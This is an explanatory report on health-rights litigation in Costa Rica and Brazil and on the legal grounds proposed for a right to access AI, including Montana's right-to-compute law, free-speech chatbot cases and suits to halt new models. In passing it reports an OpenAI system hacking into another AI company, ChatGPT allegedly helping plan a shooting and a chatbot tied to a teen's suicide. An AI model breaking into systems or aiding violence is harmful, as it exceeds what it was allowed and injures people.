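Patients in Costa Rica won access to treatment in court when judges stopped accepting cost as a reason to refuse it. The country's constitution does not mention a right to health, but the constitutional chamber of its Supreme Court, known as the Sala IV, derived one from the protection of human life and the right to social security. Anyone can file a claim there at any hour, without a fee or a lawyer. In 1992 the judges accepted that the public health system could refuse a patient the HIV drug AZT because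 it was expensive and not a cure. They reversed that position in 1997, when much better HIV treatment existed. By 2007 they were ruling that the system could not refuse a doctor's prescription for "eminently economic reasons".

Norheim and Wilson (2014), in *Health Rights Litigation and Access to Medicines*, examined the value of the medicines patients won in court. In 2008 patients brought 192 claims for medicines and won about half. They picked 37 successful claims at random and looked up published evidence on each drug. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. To reach the top group, a drug had to add more than one QALY, treat a disease that takes away more than five, cost less per QALY than Costa Rica's yearly income per person (about $10,800), and be supported by good trials.

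| Priority | Claims won | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2.7% | Carvedilol for heart disease |
| Medium | 10 | 27.0% | Trastuzumab for breast cancer (6 claims) |
| Low | 18 | 48.6% | Bevacizumab for colon cancer |
| Experimental | 8 | 21.6% | Nilotinib for leukaemia |

About 70% of the claims fell into the bottom two groups, and the study concluded that litigation had not clearly made access to medicines fairer. With a sample of only 37, the true share could be roughly 55% to 80%. The study also left out surgery, waiting lists and failed claims, and had no data on patients' wealth.

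The labels can mislead too. "Low priority" often meant expensive rather than useless. Three of the 18 low-priority claims, two for the leukaemia drug imatinib and one for dialysis supplies, scored top marks on everything except cost. Dialysis, the treatment Soobramoney sought, was low priority in this ranking, but a Costa Rican judge ordered it. The "experimental" label is even less reliable. Norheim and Wilson had found no cost-effectiveness study or official assessment for six of the eight drugs in that group. One was risperidone for autism, which they marked down because the FDA had not approved it in 2005, but the FDA approved it for irritability in autistic children in 2006. Without those eight, 18 of the remaining 29 claims (62%) were for low-priority drugs, so the main finding holds up fairly well.

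In 2014 the Sala IV agreed to work with the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, so that judges would not have to rely on the prescription alone. By then court orders were costing the public system large sums. *Have Reforms Reconciled Health Rights Litigation and Priority Setting in Costa Rica?* cites an estimate that they account for 9% of the system's spending on medicines.

### What one order can displace

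In 2003 the Sala IV deliberated for an hour before ordering the public system to buy Cerezyme for a girl with Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder. The drug cost $175,000 a year. Suppose a health fund has already committed all of its $1 million annual medicines budget when it receives the same order. Officials must cut $175,000 from something else. The table uses Norheim and Wilson's figures for three treatments they might cut, and counts only the extra cost and benefit of each over the usual alternative.

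| Treatment cut | Extra cost per patient | Patients who go without | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs | $4,130 | 42 | 148 |
| Trastuzumab for breast cancer | $29,200 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Sunitinib for advanced kidney cancer | $14,800 | 12 | 2.4 |

A year of Cerezyme can give the girl at most one QALY, so the order does more harm than good in all three cases, though the harm varies enormously. Someone who thinks her year should count three times as much as a kidney cancer patient's could defend the order if officials cut sunitinib, but nobody could reasonably defend it if they cut HIV drugs.

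Real officials rarely make this choice so openly. They may leave a nursing post empty or buy less stock, and the judge never learns what they cut because the court order specifies only the drug to buy.

### Who sues in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) dismissed arguments about money long before it wrote its current rules. In 1997 it upheld an order for the state to pay US$63,806 for a man with Duchenne muscular dystrophy to have cell transplants at an American clinic that promised a total cure. The state's lawyers objected that the treatment was experimental and that the order's reasoning would entitle every Brazilian to the best treatment in the world. The STF answered that a judge choosing between a person's life and "a financial and secondary interest of the State" had only one ethical option. Other judges repeated this passage in hundreds of rulings.

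In 2011, the legal scholar Octavio Ferraz argued in *Harming the Poor Through Social Rights Litigation* that this approach took money from programmes for everyone and gave it to people who could reach a lawyer. His main evidence was a study of 4,343 suits against the federal government between 2005 and 2009. The richer south and southeast had 56.8% of the population but 85% of the suits. The poorer north and northeast had 36% of the population and 7.5% of the suits, so the richer regions had about seven times as many suits per person.

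These figures compare regions, so a poor man in São Paulo counts as coming from a rich one. They also cover only suits against the federal government, though patients could sue their state or town instead. Ferraz had some evidence closer to individuals, but it came from a small sample in one city. In a study of 170 cases against the city of São Paulo in 2005, 63% of the claimants lived in areas with little social exclusion and 67% had private lawyers.

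Biehl, Socal and Amon (2016) studied claimants in Rio Grande do Sul, a southern state with more health suits than any other. They sampled every sixth medicine suit filed against the state in 2008, which left 1,262 after they removed miscoded cases. Public defenders represented 57% of the claimants, and 92% of the cases came from outside the state capital. About half the claimants were retired or unemployed, and fewer than 5% worked in professional, administrative or technical jobs. The median treatment cost US$185 a month. They concluded that the suits mostly served disadvantaged people, contradicting a state health secretary who had called such suits "Robin Hood in reverse".

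They had no data on income, and Ferraz objected to this in a letter, *Moving the Debate Forward in Right to Health Litigation*. Public defenders accept people who earn up to three times the minimum wage. That limit was then R$2,640 a month, while average income in the state was R$1,435. Retired people can be rich or poor. Claimants who ask to be excused from legal fees only have to declare that they cannot pay, and judges rarely check.

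The objection about income is only partly right. The R$1,435 is an average per person, including children and others who earn nothing. A family of four living on R$2,640 has R$660 each, well below that average. So the defenders' threshold shows that most claimants were not rich, but not that the very poor were suing.

The two sides contradict each other less than their exchange suggests. Rio Grande do Sul is in the rich south, so suits can cluster in a rich region even if many of the people suing there have modest incomes. The supply of lawyers may explain much of the pattern. *Right to Medicines Litigation and Universal Health Coverage* (2020), which also used a sample of the state's suits from 2008, found that a medicine suit was about seven times as likely in a municipality that had a public defender's office. The state may have opened offices where people already needed them, which could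 explain some of the difference. In Bahia, in the poorer northeast, public defenders have recently brought almost the same share of suits as in Rio Grande do Sul.

More recent work has not settled the question of income. *Three Decades Healthcare Judicialization in Minas Gerais* (2026) uses court data from Brazil's second most populous state, but it is an ecological study, which compares places rather than people.

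Since 2024, patients who sue for an unlisted drug in Brazil have had to prove that they cannot afford it. This should keep the wealthy out of these suits, but it doesn't help people who have no lawyer. Even if every claimant were poor, the money for their drugs could still come out of care for poorer people who had not sued.

### Was the money really fixed?

In the Cerezyme example, every dollar spent on one patient is taken from another. That assumption is doubtful when officials have already agreed to pay for the drug. In Rio Grande do Sul, 56% of the medicines that people sued for were on official lists, and 41% of claimants sued only for listed medicines. Of the 820 people who sued for drugs that require an application, 481 had applied before suing. Biehl and colleagues read these figures as evidence that the lawsuits exposed bad administration.

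Ferraz replied that some claimants only wanted a brand that the public system did not stock. In São Paulo in 2014, for example, 1,725 suits asked for particular versions of aspirin. Brand preference probably explains a minority of the cases in Rio Grande do Sul. When judges there specified the type of drug, they ordered a generic three times out of four.

Lawsuits may also change what the system covers. By 2014 the government had added 59 of the 329 unlisted drugs in the sample to its programmes. But Biehl and colleagues did not compare these with similar drugs that nobody had sued for, and the government would have adopted some of them anyway.

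HIV drugs are the best evidence that a health budget can cover more than expected. Costa Rica's health system called them unaffordable in 1992. After the 1997 ruling, it supplied them to every patient with a valid prescription, and illness among people with HIV fell sharply. In Norheim and Wilson's table, they cost $1,180 per QALY, the lowest figure given for any drug. A judge who compared prices in 1997 might have refused a treatment that later became excellent value.

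Generic manufacturers were cutting prices around the world, so lawsuits did not cause the whole fall in price. Court orders for individual patients may even keep prices up. A government that buys for all its patients can bargain, or threaten to override a patent, as Brazil did with the HIV drug efavirenz in 2007. One that has to supply a single patient within days must pay roughly what the seller asks. According to Ferraz, court orders supplying a little over 10,000 people in the state of São Paulo with new HIV drugs outside the official programme cost R$85 million in 2005, equal to 30% of the state's budget for high-cost drugs.

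Rulings that cover everyone in the same position avoid some of these problems. In 2009 a group of older Costa Ricans asked for the pneumococcal vaccine, which the public system gave only to small children. After hearing from the health minister's medical experts, whose evidence probably helped the claimants, the Sala IV ordered the vaccine for everyone over 65. The ruling cost $8 million a year, but nobody else had to sue to benefit. Brazilian judges have been less receptive to such cases. Ferraz writes that they treat the right to health as close to absolute when one patient sues but stress its limits in collective suits, which often fail.

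## The legal grounds for a right to AI

The patients in these cases relied on rights that were older than the drugs they wanted. Similarly, nobody wrote the rights to health or free speech with AI in mind, so people who want access to AI have to adapt an existing right or persuade legislators to create a new one. Lawyers, companies and scholars have so far proposed five main grounds for a right to AI.

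| Ground | What it protects | Who must respect it | In court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to compute | Owning and using computers, software and AI | State and local government in Montana | No known ruling |
| Free expression | Sending and receiving speech | Governments | Companies have raised it to defend chatbots, without a final answer |
| Right to science | Sharing in the benefits of scientific progress | States that joined a UN treaty | Used against a ban on fertility treatment, with no known AI case |
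| Right to health | Treatment, which can include medical software | Governments and public insurers | Many rulings on medicines |
| Proposed rights to AI | A say in how AI works, or fair access to it | Depends on the proposal | None |

### Montana's right to compute

In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to pass a right-to-compute law. The *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025) allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources only when this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard is called strict scrutiny, and in 2006 two appeals judges wanted the FDA to meet it before it could keep experimental drugs from dying patients.

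The definitions make the right very broad. "Computational resources" include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning. The restrictions that need justifying include laws, ordinances, permits and tests. If a Montana agency required developers to pass a safety evaluation before releasing a model, they could challenge the evaluation. The agency would then have to show that the evaluation was necessary, which is hard to do before anyone has examined the model.

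The Act gives four examples of a compelling interest:

1. Ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy.
2. Dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public.
3. Protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content.
4. Preventing or stopping common-law nuisances caused by data centres.

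None of the four interests covers AI that helps someone build a weapon or acts outside its operator's control, but judges can accept other interests and would almost certainly consider preventing mass deaths compelling. The dispute would be about whether the government had shown that a particular restriction was necessary.

The Act's only safety duty falls on organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure, and only if the AI makes consequential decisions or plays a substantial part in them. They must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They write it after they deploy the system, and the section sets no deadline or penalty. An earlier version of the bill also required a way to shut the system down, but legislators removed that requirement. Western Montana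 News nevertheless reported that the law included a shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual reviews.

The right doesn't override federal law, and it doesn't bind companies, so a Montanan whose AI provider closes her account has no claim under it. Because it is an ordinary statute, Montana's legislature can repeal it or pass a later law that conflicts with it, though until then the Act would still restrain cities and state agencies.

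The wording leaves some doubt about when the test applies. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) refers to government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A judge could take this to mean that every restriction on computing infringes those rights, or could apply the test only to restrictions that would infringe them even without the Act, in which case the Act would add little to Montana's constitution. Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) supports the broader interpretation because it applies the test to "any restrictions" on lawful computing.

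### Which states followed

Montana's law quickly became a template. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, wrote an essentially identical one, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. But Montana was still the only state to have enacted such a law in early 2026, according to Barkley and Chinault's *Right to compute explained*, and later records of the bills in New Hampshire and Ohio do not show either being enacted.

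| State | Measure | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment (CACR 6) | House rejected it in January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | Ordinary bill (HB 1124) | House passed it in March 2026, and the Senate sent it for further study in May |
| Ohio | Ordinary bill (HB 392) | House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, but the House had not passed it by August |
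| South Carolina | Ordinary bill (H. 4657) | In a House committee in March 2026 |
| Idaho | Ordinary bill | Failed in committee |

The dates for Ohio come from FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) and the Ohio House's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, and the position in South Carolina comes from the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Gizmodo's *Right-to-compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills skyrocket* reports that Idaho's bill failed and that South Dakota has also considered one.

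New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment would have been much harder to undo than Montana's statute. It would have guaranteed individuals the right to use computational resources, including networks, and banned unreasonable discriminatory rates. That ban would apparently have applied to private internet companies, unlike any other right-to-compute proposal. In November 2025 the House Judiciary Committee, which included one of the amendment's sponsors, Bob Lynn, voted 17–0 against it.

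The New Hampshire House's *House Record* (2025) gives the committee's reasons. Without clear definitions, the amendment could lead to many lawsuits, including some over internet prices. It might weaken laws that protect children from harmful material online, or even give predators a constitutional defence. Legislators could not easily fix these problems because the wording would be in the constitution. The New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025) shows that the full House rejected the amendment on 7 January 2026.

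The ordinary bill addressed the committee's last objection. A House committee backed it 15–0, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), and the House passed it. A Senate committee then voted 5–0 to refer it for interim study. At the end of a legislature's two-year term, that usually means supporters have to start again.

### Who should have to justify what

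Supporters of a right to compute want to shift the burden of proof to the government. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* that such a right makes innovators "innocent until proven guilty". Steve Cobb, who gave the idea to New Hampshire's sponsor, Keith Ammon, argued that existing laws already punish people who do bad things with computers. Ammon worried that AI rules would leave three giant companies in control because startups could not afford to comply.

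ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* counts more than 2,000 bills on AI and related technologies across the 50 states, and more than 100 laws enacted in 2025. Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, say a right to compute would prevent situations such as a family needing official approval to run a powerful AI system on its home server, or a startup having to clear a vague licensing process because its product uses AI. They would regulate harmful conduct instead of computing capacity.

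Barkley and Chinault cite California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as a step towards such permissions. However, the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and families don't run such models on home servers. They accept that the thresholds were meant for the largest developers and worry mainly that later laws would lower them. That could happen, but legislators could deal with it by fixing a high threshold while keeping rules for the largest models.

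Punishing harmful conduct works well for fraud or harassment, where someone can identify the victim and the culprit afterwards. It works less well when the harm is hard to trace or impossible to reverse. When the US Environmental Protection Agency had the burden of proof for restricting chemicals, it restricted only five in 35 years. Montana's test is stricter.

Eric Gastfriend directs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules. He called the idea "deeply out of touch" because polls show strong public support for regulation, and argued that legislators had acted too late on social media. Gizmodo reports that other critics think the laws mainly help large corporations that want to build data centres. Montana's exception for nuisances should let a town act against a data centre that keeps its neighbours awake, but it may not cover a rule meant to keep electricity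 prices down.

Ammon and these critics may both be right about who benefits. A startup gains if it needs no licence to release a product, and the largest companies gain too, because licensing proposals mostly target them.

### The right to receive what a chatbot writes

Free expression is an older ground, and it protects people who receive information as well as people who supply it. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), a case brought by consumers, the US Supreme Court struck down a Virginia law that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. The Court noted that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", so customers could challenge a law that silenced a willing pharmacist but could not make a reluctant one advertise.

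For AI, this would be a liberty right against the government. It might help a user whose state banned a chatbot that its developer wanted to offer, but it would not help a researcher who wanted a model its developer had decided not to release.

The first question is whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered it in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where people talk to imitations of celebrities and fictional characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which she said had helped to develop the app. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

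Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage" (WUFT, 2025). But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, even though the users had not sued. The company still had to persuade her that the output was speech.

The headline of Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) overstates the ruling, because Conway left the question open. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights the words "at this stage" and notes that not all courts are enthusiastic about a listener's right to receive speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, criticises Conway's analysis as cursory. A company cannot automatically appeal a federal judge's refusal to dismiss a case, and the parties have since reportedly settled, according to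 midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. Other judges can therefore consider Conway's reasoning, but they have no decision from a higher court.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes a 2025 California law that requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexually explicit material that minors can see. It also reports the argument that lawsuits over chatbots affect users' freedom to receive information. In October 2026 OpenAI was invoking the First Amendment to defend itself against a lawsuit by a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers her reply to the First Amendment defense.

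Both Garcia and the widow asked for damages, so neither case concerned a user who had lost access. The closest dispute to a ban is over a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. In *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis expect the law to fail because it is so broad, although they have no sympathy for the apps.

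A ruling on social media may make such challenges harder. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Edward Davila, refused to block a state law that limits personalised feeds for minors. He reasoned that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not the company's speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A state's lawyer could argue the same about a chatbot, which responds to whatever the user types. The comparison is imperfect because a feed selects posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes new sentences.

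Even if judges accept that chatbots produce speech, a government can restrict access to them for a good enough reason. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. About 170 million Americans used the video app, and some of them had sued to keep it. The justices assumed that the law burdened free expression, but they did not think Congress had passed it because of what people said on the app, so they applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. They ruled that the law passed this test because it was meant to stop China from collecting data on so many Americans.

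Users had more success against Turkey, which blocked all of YouTube from 2008 to 2010. Three law professors who used the site in their work took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), the court held that Turkey had violated their right to receive and impart information, because Turkish law did not authorise officials to block an entire site over some of its contents. The professors did not have to own the site or post on it to win.

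The TikTok ruling is the more useful guide to a national security ban on a foreign AI model, while *Cengiz* is more useful when a government blocks a general-purpose chatbot because it dislikes some of the answers. Neither case is much of a guide to a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, where the outcome would depend on how much proof of the danger judges demanded.

### A share in scientific progress

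Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, gives everyone the right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so Americans cannot rely on it in court.

The UN committee that monitors the treaty explained this right in *General Comment No. 25* (2020). It counts information and communications technology among the applications of science, which clearly includes AI. The committee wants governments to remove unjustified barriers to access and ensure people can get the applications they need for their health and other basic rights. If a government limits access, it must do so by law and choose the least restrictive measure that would work. The comment could help someone challenge a ban on AI, and perhaps support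 a claim to publicly funded AI.

The same comment endorses precaution in stronger terms than the Rio Declaration. The committee expects governments to act against possible "unacceptable harm" even without full certainty. It defines this harm as anything that threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequate thought for the rights of those affected.

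The committee adds that precaution should not block scientific progress that benefits humanity. When people disagree about a risk, it wants governments to publish what is known and let the public debate whether to accept that risk. It asks governments to widen the benefits of AI and other new technologies while reducing the risks, and to make companies check how their products affect human rights. A government that requires safety tests before release and a person suing that government could therefore both cite the document.

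Courts have rarely used the right to science, and they have usually combined it with another right. In 2000 Costa Rica's constitutional court, the Sala IV, banned in vitro fertilisation (IVF) because the procedure destroys some embryos. Couples challenged the ban, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012) that it violated their rights to private and family life. The judges drew on the right to benefit from scientific progress to find that reproductive freedom includes access to the medical technology people need to exercise it.

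That ruling is a precedent for using the right to science to lift a ban. But doctors had been using IVF for more than thirty years by then, and the judges could examine its record in other countries, whereas a new AI model has no such record. The UN committee can also hear complaints against states that have agreed to this. In 2019 it found that Italy had violated a couple's right to health in another IVF case, but it rejected their separate complaint about scientific research under article 15 as inadmissible.

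### Medical software and the right to health

The legal case for access to medical AI is more familiar. Regulators such as the FDA and Anvisa treat software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, so a patient can ask them to approve it and ask a health system to pay for it. In *General Comment No. 14* (2000), the same UN committee said that the right to health requires care of good quality, including "scientifically approved" drugs and hospital equipment. A patient who relies on the treaty would therefore have a stronger claim to an approved tool for reading scans than to a general chatbot untested for that purpose.

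Germany already has something close to a claim right to medical software. Under a 2019 law, people with public health insurance are entitled to apps on the federal regulator's list, usually on a doctor's prescription. To get an app listed, a company must show that it benefits patients. If the company has only promising early data, the regulator can list the app provisionally, normally for up to a year, while the company runs a study and insurers pay for the app. This resembles South Africa's conditional approval of nevirapine. The German scheme excludes the highest-risk devices, which could do the most harm during a year of provisional use.

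In Brazil, a patient could sue the public system for medical software under article 196 of the constitution, and might win more easily than if they sued for a drug. The Supreme Court's strict conditions for unlisted treatments apply only to medicines, as Justice Zanin confirmed when he set aside a decision about special milk. A patient seeking an AI device would not have to meet them unless the court extended them to devices.

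The right to health offers less help against a ban, at least in the United States, where there is no federal right to health to invoke. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for support tasks such as paperwork. An Illinois resident who wanted a chatbot as a therapist could argue that the ban stops her from receiving speech, but the state would answer that it is regulating a profession.

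### Proposals for a right to AI itself

Some scholars would prefer a right specific to AI. *The Right to AI* (2025), by Rashid Mushkani and colleagues, proposes a right for people and communities to take part in developing and governing the AI systems that affect their lives, though this right would not entitle anyone to use a model. The paper draws on the "right to the city", an idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who thought that a city's inhabitants should help to shape it. It treats AI as public infrastructure built partly from data that society produced, and argues that communities should own and manage such data collectively.

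Under this proposal, a community could choose to have less AI. Its members might vote against facial recognition in their streets or insist on more testing before a hospital adopted a system. The right would be a poor basis for an individual suing over a withheld model, but it might let the people a model could harm take part in the decision. In the medical cases, the people at risk were usually absent from court.

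In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025), Jon Crowcroft and colleagues argue that access to what AI systems produce should not be only a commercial service, because the systems derive much of their value from publicly produced knowledge. They also recognise that AI uses a great deal of energy and computing capacity. Unlimited use may leave later generations worse off, but if companies ration AI by price, poorer people will fall behind. They propose a right that protects both later generations and poorer people, supported by a network that would run AI more efficiently and closer to its users.

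The proposal addresses a difficulty Thiagraj Soobramoney faced when he sued for dialysis. A right to a limited resource means little until someone decides how much each person gets and who goes first. A court could not work this out from the right alone, so legislators would have to write the rules for sharing computing capacity before anyone could enforce the right.

Demand for a right to AI may grow as people come to depend on the technology. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the British writer O'Malley (2026) describes running out of his allowance of AI use although he counts himself as middle-class, which suggests that the shortage affects heavy users as well as poor ones. If a government subsidised everybody's use, most of the money could go to people like him, much as Ferraz feared that health lawsuits in Brazil favoured people who could reach a lawyer.

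### Asking a judge to stop new models

While some people seek a right to use AI, others are asking courts to halt its development. On 12 November 2026, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models.

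The plaintiffs base their claim on California's unfair competition law, not on a constitutional right to safety. That law lets a judge halt a business practice that breaks another law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computer systems. This wording closely resembles California's definition of a public nuisance.

Before a judge considers any of this, the groups must show that they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms the companies' models could cause. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to a health insurer's policy, so this part of the case is plausible.

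The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the risk that people will permanently lose control of the technology. The attacks are the groups' strongest evidence. In July, for example, an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company, a kind of interference with property that a judge can recognise. But evidence of break-ins is a stronger reason to order more secure testing than to halt all new models.

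The groups also use the companies' warnings against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly. Such statements help show that the danger is serious and that the companies know about it. But judges should be careful about treating them as admissions of wrongdoing, because if a company's warnings become evidence against it, its lawyers will tell it to stop giving them.

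The companies could defend themselves by asserting their users' rights, as Conway allowed Character Technologies to do, since an order against new models would also affect everyone who wanted to use them. The people asking for caution would be in court and most of those who might benefit from access would not, which is the reverse of the situation in the medical cases.

### How much proof a government needs

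Congress could settle some of these questions by deciding when the government may block a model. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. AI model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, which it described as "not precise enough".

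The word "imminent" matters most for risks that are serious but uncertain. In the earlier worked example, waiting was the better choice if the chance of the unstoppable hazard was above about 2%. A government with good evidence of a 5% chance would have a strong reason to delay the model, but would probably fail to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The standard would work better for a model already causing harm, when a court order might come too late.

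Anthropic's draft is still more cautious than giving officials no power to block models. It also has an advantage over letting a regulator decide without review, because officials would have to present their evidence to a judge before denying people access.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act rules on general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

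Under article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent or persuade a judge first. A company that refuses risks a fine, but it can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts afterwards.

Europeans who used the model would find it harder to challenge the restriction. EU law generally lets private parties challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually, and one user among millions would struggle to show this. If the company accepted the restriction, its users might have nobody to bring the case for them.

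## Testing the medical cases against AI

No known ruling has forced a government to supply an AI model, or to lift a safety rule so that somebody could use one. The three lawsuits in this section are therefore hypothetical, and involve a patient in Brazil, a programmer in an American state, and public hospitals that a government left out of a trial.

### Hypothetical suit A: an uncleared diagnostic tool in Brazil

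Ana, a patient in Bahia, has had fevers and weight loss for two years, and her doctors cannot find the cause. One of them has read about an AI system that questions patients, chooses tests and suggests a diagnosis. Its maker sells it to hospitals abroad, but Anvisa has not cleared it for Brazil. Ana sues the state government to make it pay for the system and asks for an interim order.

The judge would have to find out which rules apply. The strictest do not, because Theme 6, which sets the conditions for unlisted drugs, and Theme 1234, on who pays for them, cover only medicines. Machado Meyer lists medical devices, prostheses and procedures among the things they leave out, and regulators normally class diagnostic software as a device. The severity of Ana's illness would not change this, because the two themes depend on the legal status of the medicine, according to a technical note from the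 state court of Minas Gerais (TJMG, 2025).

This limit appears to have survived later rulings. In early 2026 Justice Mendes asked the other justices to endorse a negotiated change to Theme 1234, but no known ruling has extended either theme to devices. Theme 500, which bars orders for experimental drugs, also refers only to medicines. Brazilian judges therefore have detailed instructions for a drug with ten years of trials behind it, but much vaguer ones for software that has never been through a trial.

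The judge could fall back on STA 175, the 2010 ruling about treatments in general, and ask whether the public system's own services, such as specialists at a teaching hospital, have failed Ana and whether the AI system is still experimental. If it is, her claim would fail. In Theme 1234 the STF described the courts' usual role in health as secondary, beginning when some part of a broad policy is defective. Ana would struggle to identify a defect, because she cannot accuse Anvisa of delay if the maker has never applied to it.

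On paper, private insurance would not help her, because the STF's conditions for covering treatments outside the insurers' list include registration with Anvisa. In practice, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has been more generous with procedures and devices, as in the case about robotic cancer surgery. Signorelli and Robalinho (2026) argue in *Quem paga essa bomba?* that an STJ judgment on insulin pumps conflicts with the STF's conditions.

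### Would Microsoft's study be enough?

Ana's best evidence would be a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), directs a simulated panel of doctors who discuss what to ask and which tests to order. Older evaluations mostly used multiple-choice questions. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) quotes Dominic King, head of Microsoft AI's health unit: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

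*SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes the new test, in which the AI system starts with a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. The system can then ask questions and order medical tests, and a second AI model, the "gatekeeper", answers from the full case file. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper invents a realistic one. When the system commits to a diagnosis, another model scores it from 1 to 5 against the true answer, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

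| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and the internet, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system scored 83% on a benchmark of complex cases. A cheaper version scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

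The gap is too large to be luck, because with 304 cases the margin of error on the 83% is only about four points either way. But Ana would lose if the judge applied Theme 6's standard, which calls for randomised trials and a systematic review or meta-analysis. This is a single study in which no patient took part. It measured accuracy, one of the four things Theme 6 lists, but not whether anyone's health improved.

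A judge who used a looser standard would still have reasons to doubt that the results apply to Ana. Every patient in the journal's cases had something unusual, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 ordinary patients have a rare disease, and that a tool finds 83% of them but wrongly suggests a rare disease for 5% of the others. It would correctly flag about 8 patients and wrongly flag about 500. Ana has been ill for two years, so a suggestion of a rare disease is more likely to be right for her than for an ordinary patient, but nobody knows how much more likely.

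The comparison with doctors is also incomplete, because the study's physicians worked alone, whereas Ana's alternative is a specialist team. She would not use the system alone either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes two earlier randomised studies of doctors who used GPT-4, a much older model. In one, the doctors reasoned no better than colleagues with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the other, they improved modestly.

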